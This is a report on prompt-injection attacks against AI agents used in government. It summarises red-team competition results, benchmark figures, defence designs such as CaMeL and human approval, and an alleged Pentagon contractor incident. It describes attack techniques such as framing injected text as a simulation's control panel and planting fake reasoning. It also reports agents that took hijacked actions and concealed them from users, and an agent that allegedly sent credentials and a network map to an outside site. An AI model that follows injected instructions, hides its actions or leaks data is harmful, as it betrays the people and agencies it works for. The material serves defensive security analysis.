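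CAISI has since found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are easier to hijack than leading US models, according to its article *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attackers could more easily get them to send phishing emails, run malware and give away users' login credentials. This matters to governments partly because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to run, so a contractor could build one into a product without the agency noticing. But the comparison was with leading US models, and US models are not necessarily robust. In the competition the article discusses, a Google model had the worst overall rate of successful attacks.

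### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a red-team competition on indirect prompt injection with support from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers, and published the results in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded.

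Each scenario began with the agent partway through a job. The participant could see the conversation so far, knew which harmful action to trigger, and controlled one passage in an email, file or web page. The agent then had one turn to respond, during which it could call several tools. In most scenarios, the participant won only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

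One scenario closely resembles office work in a government department. A user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and an attacker has written one of the emails in the inbox. If the attack succeeds, the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user sees a summary that looks normal and misses the deadline.

Every model failed at least once. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 scenarios, because the organisers left out the four from a preliminary round.

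The headline rates probably understate the danger in one respect, because a hijack usually counted only if the agent also concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed about 24% of its harmful actions, which implies that it took the harmful action in around 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. Concealment matters a great deal for a skewed summary but less for theft, because a user who reads that the agent has emailed out a personnel file can no longer prevent it.

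The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. About 3% of all attempts succeeded, but an attempt was any exchange with a model, including the many that participants abandoned without asking for a verdict. Of the roughly 68,000 attacks they submitted for judging, 13% succeeded.

Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. For an agency facing a patient adversary, Claude's 13 out of 37 is more worrying than its 0.5% attack success rate in the same competition.

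Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that called tools for tasks such as shopping, finance and healthcare, compared with 3.1% against agents that operated a computer through its screen and 2.5% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, more closely resembled the material in the models' safety training. If so, agents may be more vulnerable in government casework, since models have probably seen far fewer visa files than software repositories during that training.

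### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker who can't reach a ministry's agent can practise on a commercial model first. To test how well attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models in the competition and two others.

Attacks transferred much better from robust models to weaker ones than in the other direction. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and one of the weaker ones, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agency uses would therefore do best to practise on the hardest one available. Attackers targeting GenAI.mil can know which companies' models it offers, because the Pentagon has announced them. But the government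 versions may have different filters and settings, so an attack that works on the public product could fail there.

Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with almost no rewriting. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, all from the same participant, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They presented the situation to the model as a simulation with its own control panel, so that the injected instructions looked like commands from whoever was running the simulation. The most successful technique across the competition was to plant fake reasoning, written to look like the model's own thoughts. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion would predict this, since they found that the style of a passage can outweigh its label.

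But transfer was unreliable. Successful attacks often failed when the researchers reran them on the same model, although at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families. This is a much bigger problem for a spy with one chance to slip a document into a file than for someone who can send twenty emails.

### Are more capable models safer?

An agency that buys the most capable model will not necessarily get the one that is hardest to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, meaning that more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but with so few models it was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). Even if the correlation is real, it would account for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success rates between models.

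Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than raw capability in resisting attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within Anthropic's family, attacks succeeded less often on the larger models, at 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku.

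They report a similar result from Gray Swan's larger 2025 competition. That contest covered only agents that call tools and did not require attackers to hide what they had done, so its success rates are not directly comparable with those from 2026. The agreement between the two competitions on training is more informative because they used different scenarios and rules. It means that buyers can't use a model's mathematics or coding scores as a substitute for an injection test.

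### From one attempt to many

A success rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker rarely has to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1-0.995^{100}$, or about 39%. At 8.5%, the chance for ten attempts is $1-0.915^{10}$, or about 59%. A public mailbox could receive a thousand hostile emails in a year, and at the lower rate the chance that at least one would work is over 99%.

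Real attempts are not independent, however. In the 2025 experiment with five attacker goals, the average success rate on one attempt was 57%. Two independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded at least once about 82% of the time, but the institute's staff reached only 80% after 25 attempts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have passed 78.6% on the eighth try.

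The likely reason is that some combinations of job and attack work nearly every time, others almost never do, and repeating a hopeless attack achieves little. Suppose that participants in the competition spread their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 evenly over the 37 scenarios, and that the successes fell evenly across the 13 in which anyone succeeded. The success rate would then be about 1.4% in those 13 and zero in the other 24. An attacker who made 100 attempts on a scenario picked at random would have a 27% chance of at least one success, while one who knew which scenarios were weak and chose one of them would have a 76% chance. The simple formula gives 39% in both cases, so it overstates the risk for a typical office and understates it for an office with a weak workflow that an attacker has identified.

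Attackers also learn, which raises their chance of success. During the competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. For several models, successes rose faster for a while, possibly because participants were reusing an approach that had worked. A laboratory test that repeats one attack 200 times won't show that effect.

Neither AgentDojo nor the competition included defenders who could learn from an attack. An office that notices a strange instruction in one CV can search the other applications and warn other offices. Agencies that use the same model also share its weaknesses, so an attacker who targets a hundred of them does not get a hundred independent chances to succeed.

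### Results for models released in 2026

Most of the models in the competition date from 2025, and newer ones resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed against 45% of them and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed against 16%. Developers now publish their own prompt injection results in system cards, the testing documents they release with each model.

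TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* summarises figures that OpenAI released in August 2026 for its GPT-5.6 models. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models. Direct attacks on the Sol version succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77%. In October, OpenAI reported that its next-generation model, GPT-6 Sol, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Indirect attacks are the relevant ones for government agents that read outsiders' documents, and they succeeded far more often than direct attacks in both generations.

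Anthropic reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark that gives the attacker up to 15 attempts. The Decoder puts attackers' success rate at 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, released in summer 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them described that model as the company's most robust yet on an external injection benchmark.

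| Model | Test | What the figure counts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Success on one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Success by the 200th attempt | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
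| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding setting | Success in 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | Success after 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Success after 15 attempts | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | Share of 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
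| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Share of attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Share not resisted | 2.87% | Cross |

These figures do not support ranking Anthropic against OpenAI, because the two companies' models faced different attacks in different settings. A 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts is also a much stronger result than 2.0% on a single attempt. Comparisons within one test are safer, and they show progress. The rate on the Gray Swan benchmark fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

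Opus 4.6's vulnerability to prompt injection depended heavily on what the agent was doing. No attack succeeded in a restricted coding setting, but a persistent attacker succeeded most of the time when the model used a graphical interface. The second result is more relevant to an agency that wants an agent to click through an old case-management system.

The zero result for Opus 5's browser agent is the most encouraging in the table, but it is based on 129 scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, and an attacker will look for situations the testers left out. OpenAI made a similar point about its alignment tests (checks on whether a model behaves as intended) in September, when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that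 "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Scores on established tests may also overstate how well new models resist attacks. After the 2026 competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks that had worked on that developer's models, to help it improve them. A developer that trained on those attacks would do better against similar ones but not necessarily against new ones. The 2025 result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an extreme example of this problem, with 11% of old attacks succeeding and 81% of new ones.

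New attacks keep appearing. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though the company has an interest in showing that leading models are vulnerable. If that is right, a buyer who had looked only at the other benchmarks would have seen no successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon and wrongly concluded that it was secure.

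Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the model's system card again has a section on prompt injection. Injection figures go out of date within months, so an agency should check the card for the exact model and version it plans to use.

### How far the tests are from a government network

None of these tests ran on a working government system. The agents in AgentDojo book hotels and pay bills, and those in the competition worked for shops, clinics, banks and software teams. Cisneros-González and colleagues came closer by simulating a town hall assistant, but they too tested models in an assigned role, without a real council's records or staff. Permissions and network gateways largely determine what a hijacked agent can reach, and no scenario in AgentDojo or the competition reproduced a tax office's permissions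 or the gateways around NIPRNet.

Some of the differences make the published rates too high for a government setting. Competitors could read the conversation before attacking and knew the exact tool call they needed, whereas an outsider writing to a ministry would have to guess at both. The organisers also asked AI companies to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs. For Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the chance that an attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%, which helps but does not solve the problem. Separate tests measure how much filters and other defences help against attackers who adapt to them.

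Other differences make the rates too low. Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That is fair given what the attackers knew about the conversation, but not given their skill or effort. The prize money came to less than 90 dollars per participant, a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, and the rates average their attempts with those of beginners. A foreign intelligence service can pay specialists for months or recruit an insider to find out which tools the agent has. It can also plant text in several documents that an agent will read over several days, whereas the competition allowed only one passage and one turn.

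The tests also provide little evidence about skewed summaries. AgentDojo's programs can easily check whether money has moved or a file has disappeared, but they are less suited to judging whether a summary of a bid is fair. AgentDojo comes close with one attacker goal, which is to make the agent tell the user that a particular hotel is gorgeous and not to be missed. A procurement version would plant similar praise in a supplier's bid and measure how far the supplier rose in the ranking.

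Agencies could run that kind of test themselves. The software for both AgentDojo and the Gray Swan competition is public, so a department could replace the simulated shops and banks with copies of its own tools, filled with invented records. The stronger attacks are harder to get, because Gray Swan has published only 95 of the successful ones, all of which worked on Qwen and none on the commercial models. But it has given the full set to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, so the US and UK governments already hold thousands of attacks they could try on their own agents.

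## How well the proposed defences work in tests

Some defences against prompt injection make a model less likely to follow hostile text. Others assume that it sometimes will, and limit what the agent can then do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, calls the first kind probabilistic controls and the second deterministic. A limit written in ordinary code, unlike a probabilistic control, doesn't weaken when an attacker keeps trying, but it usually blocks some legitimate work too.

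Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, compared both kinds on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 629 attack scenarios. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The attacks were a fixed set, and no one was available to approve actions that a defence had blocked.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate (share of scenarios) | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
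| None | | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 44.6% | 87.6% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 49.2% | 81.7% |
| Detector | Screens outside text for attacks | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to a policy derived from the request | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan first and checks where values came from | 0.2% | 38.0% |
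| Kairos | Holds doubtful actions until there is more evidence | 2.7% | 85.1% |

Kairos is the researchers' own system. They ran each setup once, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

### Training, marking and filtering

Instruction training changes the model itself. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy is one version, and another is Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore commands in the data it processes. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces a harder benchmark with more open-ended tasks, reports that attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% of the time on the new benchmark. The share of tasks the model completed under attack fell from about 80% to 53.4%. Open-ended tasks are closer to a caseworker's job, where the next step often depends on what the last file contained.

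Marking changes how the software presents outside text, without changing the model. Spotlighting puts markers around that text or encodes it to make its origin more obvious to the model. In Hempel and colleagues' test it made no useful difference to GPT-4.1, as one would expect from Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion. Sandwiching did better on another model, Qwen3.6-35B, where it cut attack success from 28.3% to 14.4%. Both methods are cheap and only slightly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, but an office shouldn't give an agent more access because of them.

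Filters use a separate model to screen content before the agent reads it. The detector in the table stopped most of the fixed attacks, but the agent then completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks, presumably because the detector also removed harmless text that the agent needed. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded only 0.9% of the time with the same detector, but the agent completed none of its tasks. False alarms could be a particular problem in government, where forms, regulations and military orders consist largely of instructions.

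Defences tested only against fixed attacks have often done much worse against attackers who adapt. Ma, Li and colleagues found this in *AutoDojo* (2026) when they tried ten defences on five models.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is the best-known attempt to limit the damage from prompt injection through system design. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published it in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on a two-model arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he welcomed it as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

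Suppose a hiring officer asks an agent to open an application, find the candidate's email address and send an interview invitation. A privileged model reads only the officer's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to carry out these steps. It finishes the program before any software opens the application, and it never sees the application's contents.

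A quarantined model with no tools reads the CV and returns the address. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line and stores the address in a variable. The program can pass that variable to the email tool without the privileged model reading its contents.

If the CV contains a hidden instruction to forward the other candidates' files to an outside address, the program still has no step that opens those files, and nothing in the CV can add one. A hidden instruction can still affect what the quarantined model returns, so an attacker could replace the candidate's address with another.

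CaMeL deals with this by labelling every value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their labels to a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The hiring office's policy might require every recipient's address to come from the officer's request or the staff directory. The attacker's address would fail that check because it came from the CV.

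The candidate's real address also fails the policy, which checks where a value came from but not whether it is correct. The office must either let the officer approve the address or loosen the policy and accept some risk.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in Hempel and colleagues' test, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did with no defence. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports another rerun in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

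CaMeL's developers reported better results. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints their scores for OpenAI's o4-mini, which ranged from 62.5% of tasks in the banking setting to 81.4% in the office setting, with one successful attack in 963. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the score in the travel setting was 1.4%, so an agency can't assume that a CaMeL score from one model will hold for another.

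Much of the drop in CaMeL's task score comes from its policy checks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with the checks off and then on. Turning them on roughly halved the score, to 18 of 48 runs on each of the two models tested, but blocked every attack, whereas some had succeeded without them. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the user's task would never call for, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. The checks matter for the other 47, where the plan already includes something the attacker can use, such as a payment.

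The comparison with an undefended agent is also not entirely fair. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests count a blocked action as a failed task, while the undefended agent can take any action without approval. Few offices would let an agent make payments without approval. If a person is available to approve blocked actions, the agent can complete some of the tasks counted as failures, but the approvals take staff time.

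Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on multi-step professional tasks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, with the source policies switched off so that the remaining loss came from the fixed plan. Performance fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Planning is hard under CaMeL because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. Developers therefore have to document the format of every tool's output in advance, which could be a lot of work for an agency with old databases.

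### What CaMeL does not stop

CaMeL protects an agent's actions but does much less for the text it writes. *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, from Schmidt Sciences, a funder of the work, is therefore too generous in crediting CaMeL with resisting all known prompt injection attacks. Hidden text in Firm C's bid, for example, can still lead the quarantined model to leave the late deliveries out of a summary, even though the program runs as planned. Hempel and colleagues exclude this kind of harm from what Kairos is meant to prevent.

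CaMeL also has trouble when a document is supposed to contain instructions. Garby and colleagues built an agent with similar source tracking, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill. Source tracking can stop this only by refusing every payment based on a file. Garby and colleagues note that other systems of this type, including CaMeL, fail on the same few cases, and regard this as a limit of the whole approach. Paying invoices and acting on requisition forms are routine government work, so an office would need another check, such as matching each invoice to a purchase order.

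Using several agents together creates further problems. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted a hostile instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked three agents to use Slack to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. Each agent had its own CaMeL protection, again without source policies. The coordinating agent passed the summary, with the instruction still in it, to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider as well.

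One proposed defence sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. Across five models on an adapted version of the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of scenarios without the CaMeL defence, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, probably more because the attacks were old than because the model is robust.

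Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the CaMeL design to these agents, but this nearly doubles the text the models process. A fake cookie notice could still mislead the agent, because the model relies on what the screen shows to choose where to click.

### Simpler designs and newer ones

CaMeL is the most elaborate of a family of designs. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model can meet this standard, so each pattern gives up some generality.

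The action selector is the most restrictive design. The model matches a request to one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the result of the action. A benefits office could use it to send claimants to the right form or to their case status page. The model never reads the office's files, so hostile text in them can't affect it. However, the agent can't answer questions about what a file says or handle requests that its developers didn't foresee.

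A plan-then-execute agent lists its actions before reading anything untrusted, and nothing it reads afterwards can change the list. An attacker may still influence the details of a planned action, such as which files the agent moves and where. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an agent limited to finding and moving files could still put sensitive ones on a public drive.

In a map-reduce design, a separate model without tools reads each document and may return only a simple answer, such as yes, no or a number. Ordinary software or a second model then combines the answers. If the documents are CVs, for example, one containing injected instructions can raise its own score but can't change the others' scores. The drawbacks are that no model reads two documents together and that the answers leave out the reasons behind them.

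CaMeL is built from two more patterns, the dual-model design and code-then-execute. The last pattern, context minimisation, deletes the user's original wording once the software has turned it into a database query. This protects against direct injection by a member of the public, but the final answer can't reflect anything in the request that the query left out.

All of these defences need a developer who knows the task in advance. They are therefore poorly suited to tools such as the Pentagon's Agent Designer, where staff describe an agent in ordinary language, unless the platform itself imposes the limits.

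Later designs are meant to recover some of the lost flexibility. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that stopped every attack in AgentDojo when its policies were on. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planning model read untrusted text when necessary, then restricts what the agent may do.

Kairos instead delays decisions about doubtful actions. It runs outside the agent, allows actions that clearly fit its policy, and holds the doubtful ones while the agent keeps working on a temporary copy of its files. A second model then reviews them in light of what happened next. This kept almost all of the agent's usefulness, but the second model can be fooled. When Hempel and colleagues used attacks that adapted to the defence, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent.

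Defence researchers are also working on these designs, including Magnus Wiik Eckhoff and Gudmund Grov of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who helped develop CaMeLoT. CaMeLoT, which is research rather than a deployed system, checks CaMeL's plan before any of it runs, so an organisation can set rules about the order of steps. In a security operations centre, for example, a rule might require the incident response team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan lacks that approval, the software shows the planning model where the plan breaks the rule and requests a new plan.

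### Human approval

Asking a person to confirm each important action is the oldest of these defences and the easiest to add. It works best when the action looks obviously wrong. An officer who sees that an agent is about to email personnel files to an unknown address will probably stop it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a vigilant user to catch many such attacks on an email assistant, but to miss data hidden in an outgoing message as invisible characters.

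Users find it hard to keep checking approval requests carefully when there are many of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews 15 agent systems and finds that most ask for approval of individual commands or calls. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave too little information for the user to judge it, such as the name of a script but not what the script would do. These cases mostly involved individual users' choices and accidental damage, not attacks on government offices, but an official with a backlog has the same reason to approve requests without checking them.

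Source tracking can reduce how often an agent asks for approval. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed with OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. FIDES, which asked only when an action broke its policy, needed about 19 and completed a similar share of tasks. Their design, Prudentia, tells the planning model what the policies are so it can avoid breaking them. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 24.3% for the agent that asked before every consequential action.

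These figures measure only how often an agent interrupts people, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would always decide correctly. Fewer requests should help reviewers decide correctly, since each one can get more attention, but this experiment can't show by how much.

Prudentia can also prompt a person to vouch for a whole document instead of each action based on it. For an email listing ten jobs, the reviewer makes one decision instead of ten. But a mistake in that decision can do more harm, because the agent will then trust everything in the email, including any line the reviewer didn't notice.

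The content of approval requests matters as much as their frequency. If the approval screen shows the agent's own description of an action, an attacker who controls the agent can influence that description too. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests this with simulated reviewers, including one that relies on the agent's account, and finds that such reviewers can be misled. It is safer for ordinary software to show the actual recipient, the attachments and the source of each. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the screen should restate the user's original request and show what the action would complete when combined with earlier ones. A reviewer who sees a request to open a file and, an hour later, a request to send an email may think each is harmless.

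### Three defences on a records-search agent

Suppose a journalist asks a city for all correspondence about a bridge contract. The records officer has an agent that can search the archive, open files and send email. One archived letter, from the contractor, contains hidden text telling AI systems to leave out anything about safety defects. The table shows what the agent could still do under each of three defences, used alone.

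| Task | Map-reduce with yes-or-no answers | CaMeL with source checks | Approval before any email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark each file relevant or not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follow an unexpected lead to another file | No | No | Yes |
| Summarise the correspondence | No | Yes, but it may be false | Yes, but it may be false |
| Email the files to the journalist | Yes | Only if the address and files pass the checks | Yes, after approval |
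| Do whatever a letter asks | No | No | Yes, with high risk |

Map-reduce suits the basic search well. A separate model reads each file and marks whether it concerns the bridge contract, so an injection in the contractor's letter can at most keep that letter off the list. The other files about safety defects stay on it. The officer has to write the summary, and if one file contains a lead to another, the officer has to spot it and run a second search.

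With CaMeL, the officer could also ask the agent to collect every file number mentioned in the correspondence and open those files, because the planning model can write that step into the program beforehand. The agent can't respond to something the program didn't anticipate, such as a memo showing that the contract had another name. Hidden text in the contractor's letter could still affect the summary, since one quarantined model may read the letter along with everything else. Having that model summarise each file separately would limit the damage.

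CaMeL's labels are most useful when the agent sends the files. The journalist's address counts as trusted if the officer types it, but an address taken from an archived letter doesn't. The archive's files are probably labelled for staff only, so the software will refuse to send them until someone clears them for release. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let their agent ask for blanket clearance of private data because they judged that the right answer depends on the situation. A records office has the same reason to decide on each release separately, since it may have to withhold names or legal advice.

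When approval is the only defence, the agent keeps all its abilities and safety depends on the officer. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often when the user leaves the choice of action to a document, so a specific request such as "find correspondence about the bridge contract from 2024" is safer than "deal with this letter". Before approving the email, the officer should open the attachments rather than rely on the agent's covering note. The approval screen won't show the files that the agent left out, so the officer also needs to check a sample of those it marked irrelevant.

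## Incidents, product flaws and threat reports

Laboratory tests show what prompt injection can do to an AI agent, but not whether anyone has used it against a government. The strongest evidence of such use would be a confirmed attack, in which an investigator finds the hostile text and shows that the agent read it and then did what the attacker wanted. Flaws that researchers demonstrate in products governments use are weaker evidence, because they show that an attack would have worked but not that a criminal or spy carried one out. Detections of planted text show that people are attempting attacks. Warnings from cyber agencies and security companies are the weakest evidence, since many rely on other people's published accounts.

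In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court penalised two lawyers for a confirmed prompt injection attempt after the court's AI flagged their hidden text. The lawyers were trying to win a case, whereas a foreign intelligence service would want files and would hide its text more carefully.

### The Accenture case

A more serious case became public on 29 October 2026, when Vittoria Elliott reported in WIRED that a contractor working for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Her account relies on unnamed sources. Constantin (2026) repeated the main claims in *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* but noted that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified them.

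Several intelligence agencies use the system, which runs on NIPRNet and holds CUI. WIRED explained that CUI in general can include information about critical infrastructure, nuclear submarine propulsion and weaknesses that chemical or biological terrorists could exploit, but it was not listing this system's contents.

Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) summarises the events that WIRED's sources described. The contractor wanted the agent to write code and start cloud servers automatically, so they gave it their login credentials. The credentials carried administrative rights, and using them this way let the agent bypass the normal login security controls. The agent then saved code into the system on the contractor's behalf. While using the internet for its work, it "appears" to have sent the contractor's credentials,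 some passwords and a map of NIPRNet to a third-party website. The agent ran for two months before anyone identified it.

WIRED did not name the website, to avoid exposing the system further. It reported that NIST had already rated the site high-risk because a flaw there could let attackers feed their own instructions to AI coding agents and steal login details. That flaw is the only link between this case and prompt injection. No published account shows that anyone used it against the contractor's agent, and a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *埃森哲承包商涉國防部資安漏洞 個人AI工具傳敏感資料* (2026), makes the same point.

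An attacker could have used the flaw to make the agent hand over the credentials. The agent could also have sent them without an attacker, because a coding agent may pass login details to an outside service to complete a task. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), places the problem at the point where the agent was connecting to outside tools, which fits either explanation. To decide between them, an investigator would need to see what the agent had read from the site just before it sent the data. Because the account was personal, neither the Pentagon nor Accenture would necessarily have that record.

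Accenture denies the allegations. A spokesperson told WIRED that they were "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that the company had met its legal and contractual obligations. Accenture did not say who had investigated and, when pressed, did not dispute that some kind of incident had taken place. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks. Anthropic referred WIRED to its usage policy, which forbids users to bypass security controls without authorisation.

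Accenture's denial is hard to interpret, because "without merit" could mean that the agent was never on the network, or only that Accenture broke no rules. The first reading is less likely because Accenture would not dispute that something happened. Given this evidence, it is reasonable to believe that a personal AI agent had access to the system. It is less certain that the agent sent out credentials and a map, because WIRED hedged that claim. Nobody has shown that a prompt injection took place.

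If the sources are right about the set-up, the case is still strong evidence of exposure. The agent had private data, read text from the open internet and could send data out, which are the three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta. It also had an administrator's login. David C advises treating every tool an agent can call as if the attacker had direct access to it. By that standard, an attacker could have written code and started servers on a network that intelligence agencies use. The attacker would only have needed to get the agent to read one persuasive passage during the two months.

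The data could have helped an attacker later. Matt Triner, founder of the IT consultancy Hunter Strategy, said a network map is vital to attackers because it helps them identify the important machines and understand how systems connect. One of WIRED's sources worried that someone might now be able to log in undetected. According to 凤凰网, it is unclear what happened to the information after it left, or whether the outside service still holds it.

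凤凰网 also relays two concerns from Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency. The first is that separate pieces of CUI can add up to something that ought to be classified. For example, the location of a hazardous material and a weakness in the building that stores it might each be unclassified, but an attacker with both would know where to go and how to get in. The second is that the government's automated scanners look for programming mistakes and may not recognise a back door planted on purpose. AI agents also write code much faster than people do, which leaves reviewers with more to check. Some software goes from testing on NIPRNet to classified networks, so a back door in it could reach those networks too, but 凤凰网 found no evidence in WIRED's report that hackers had reached any classified system.

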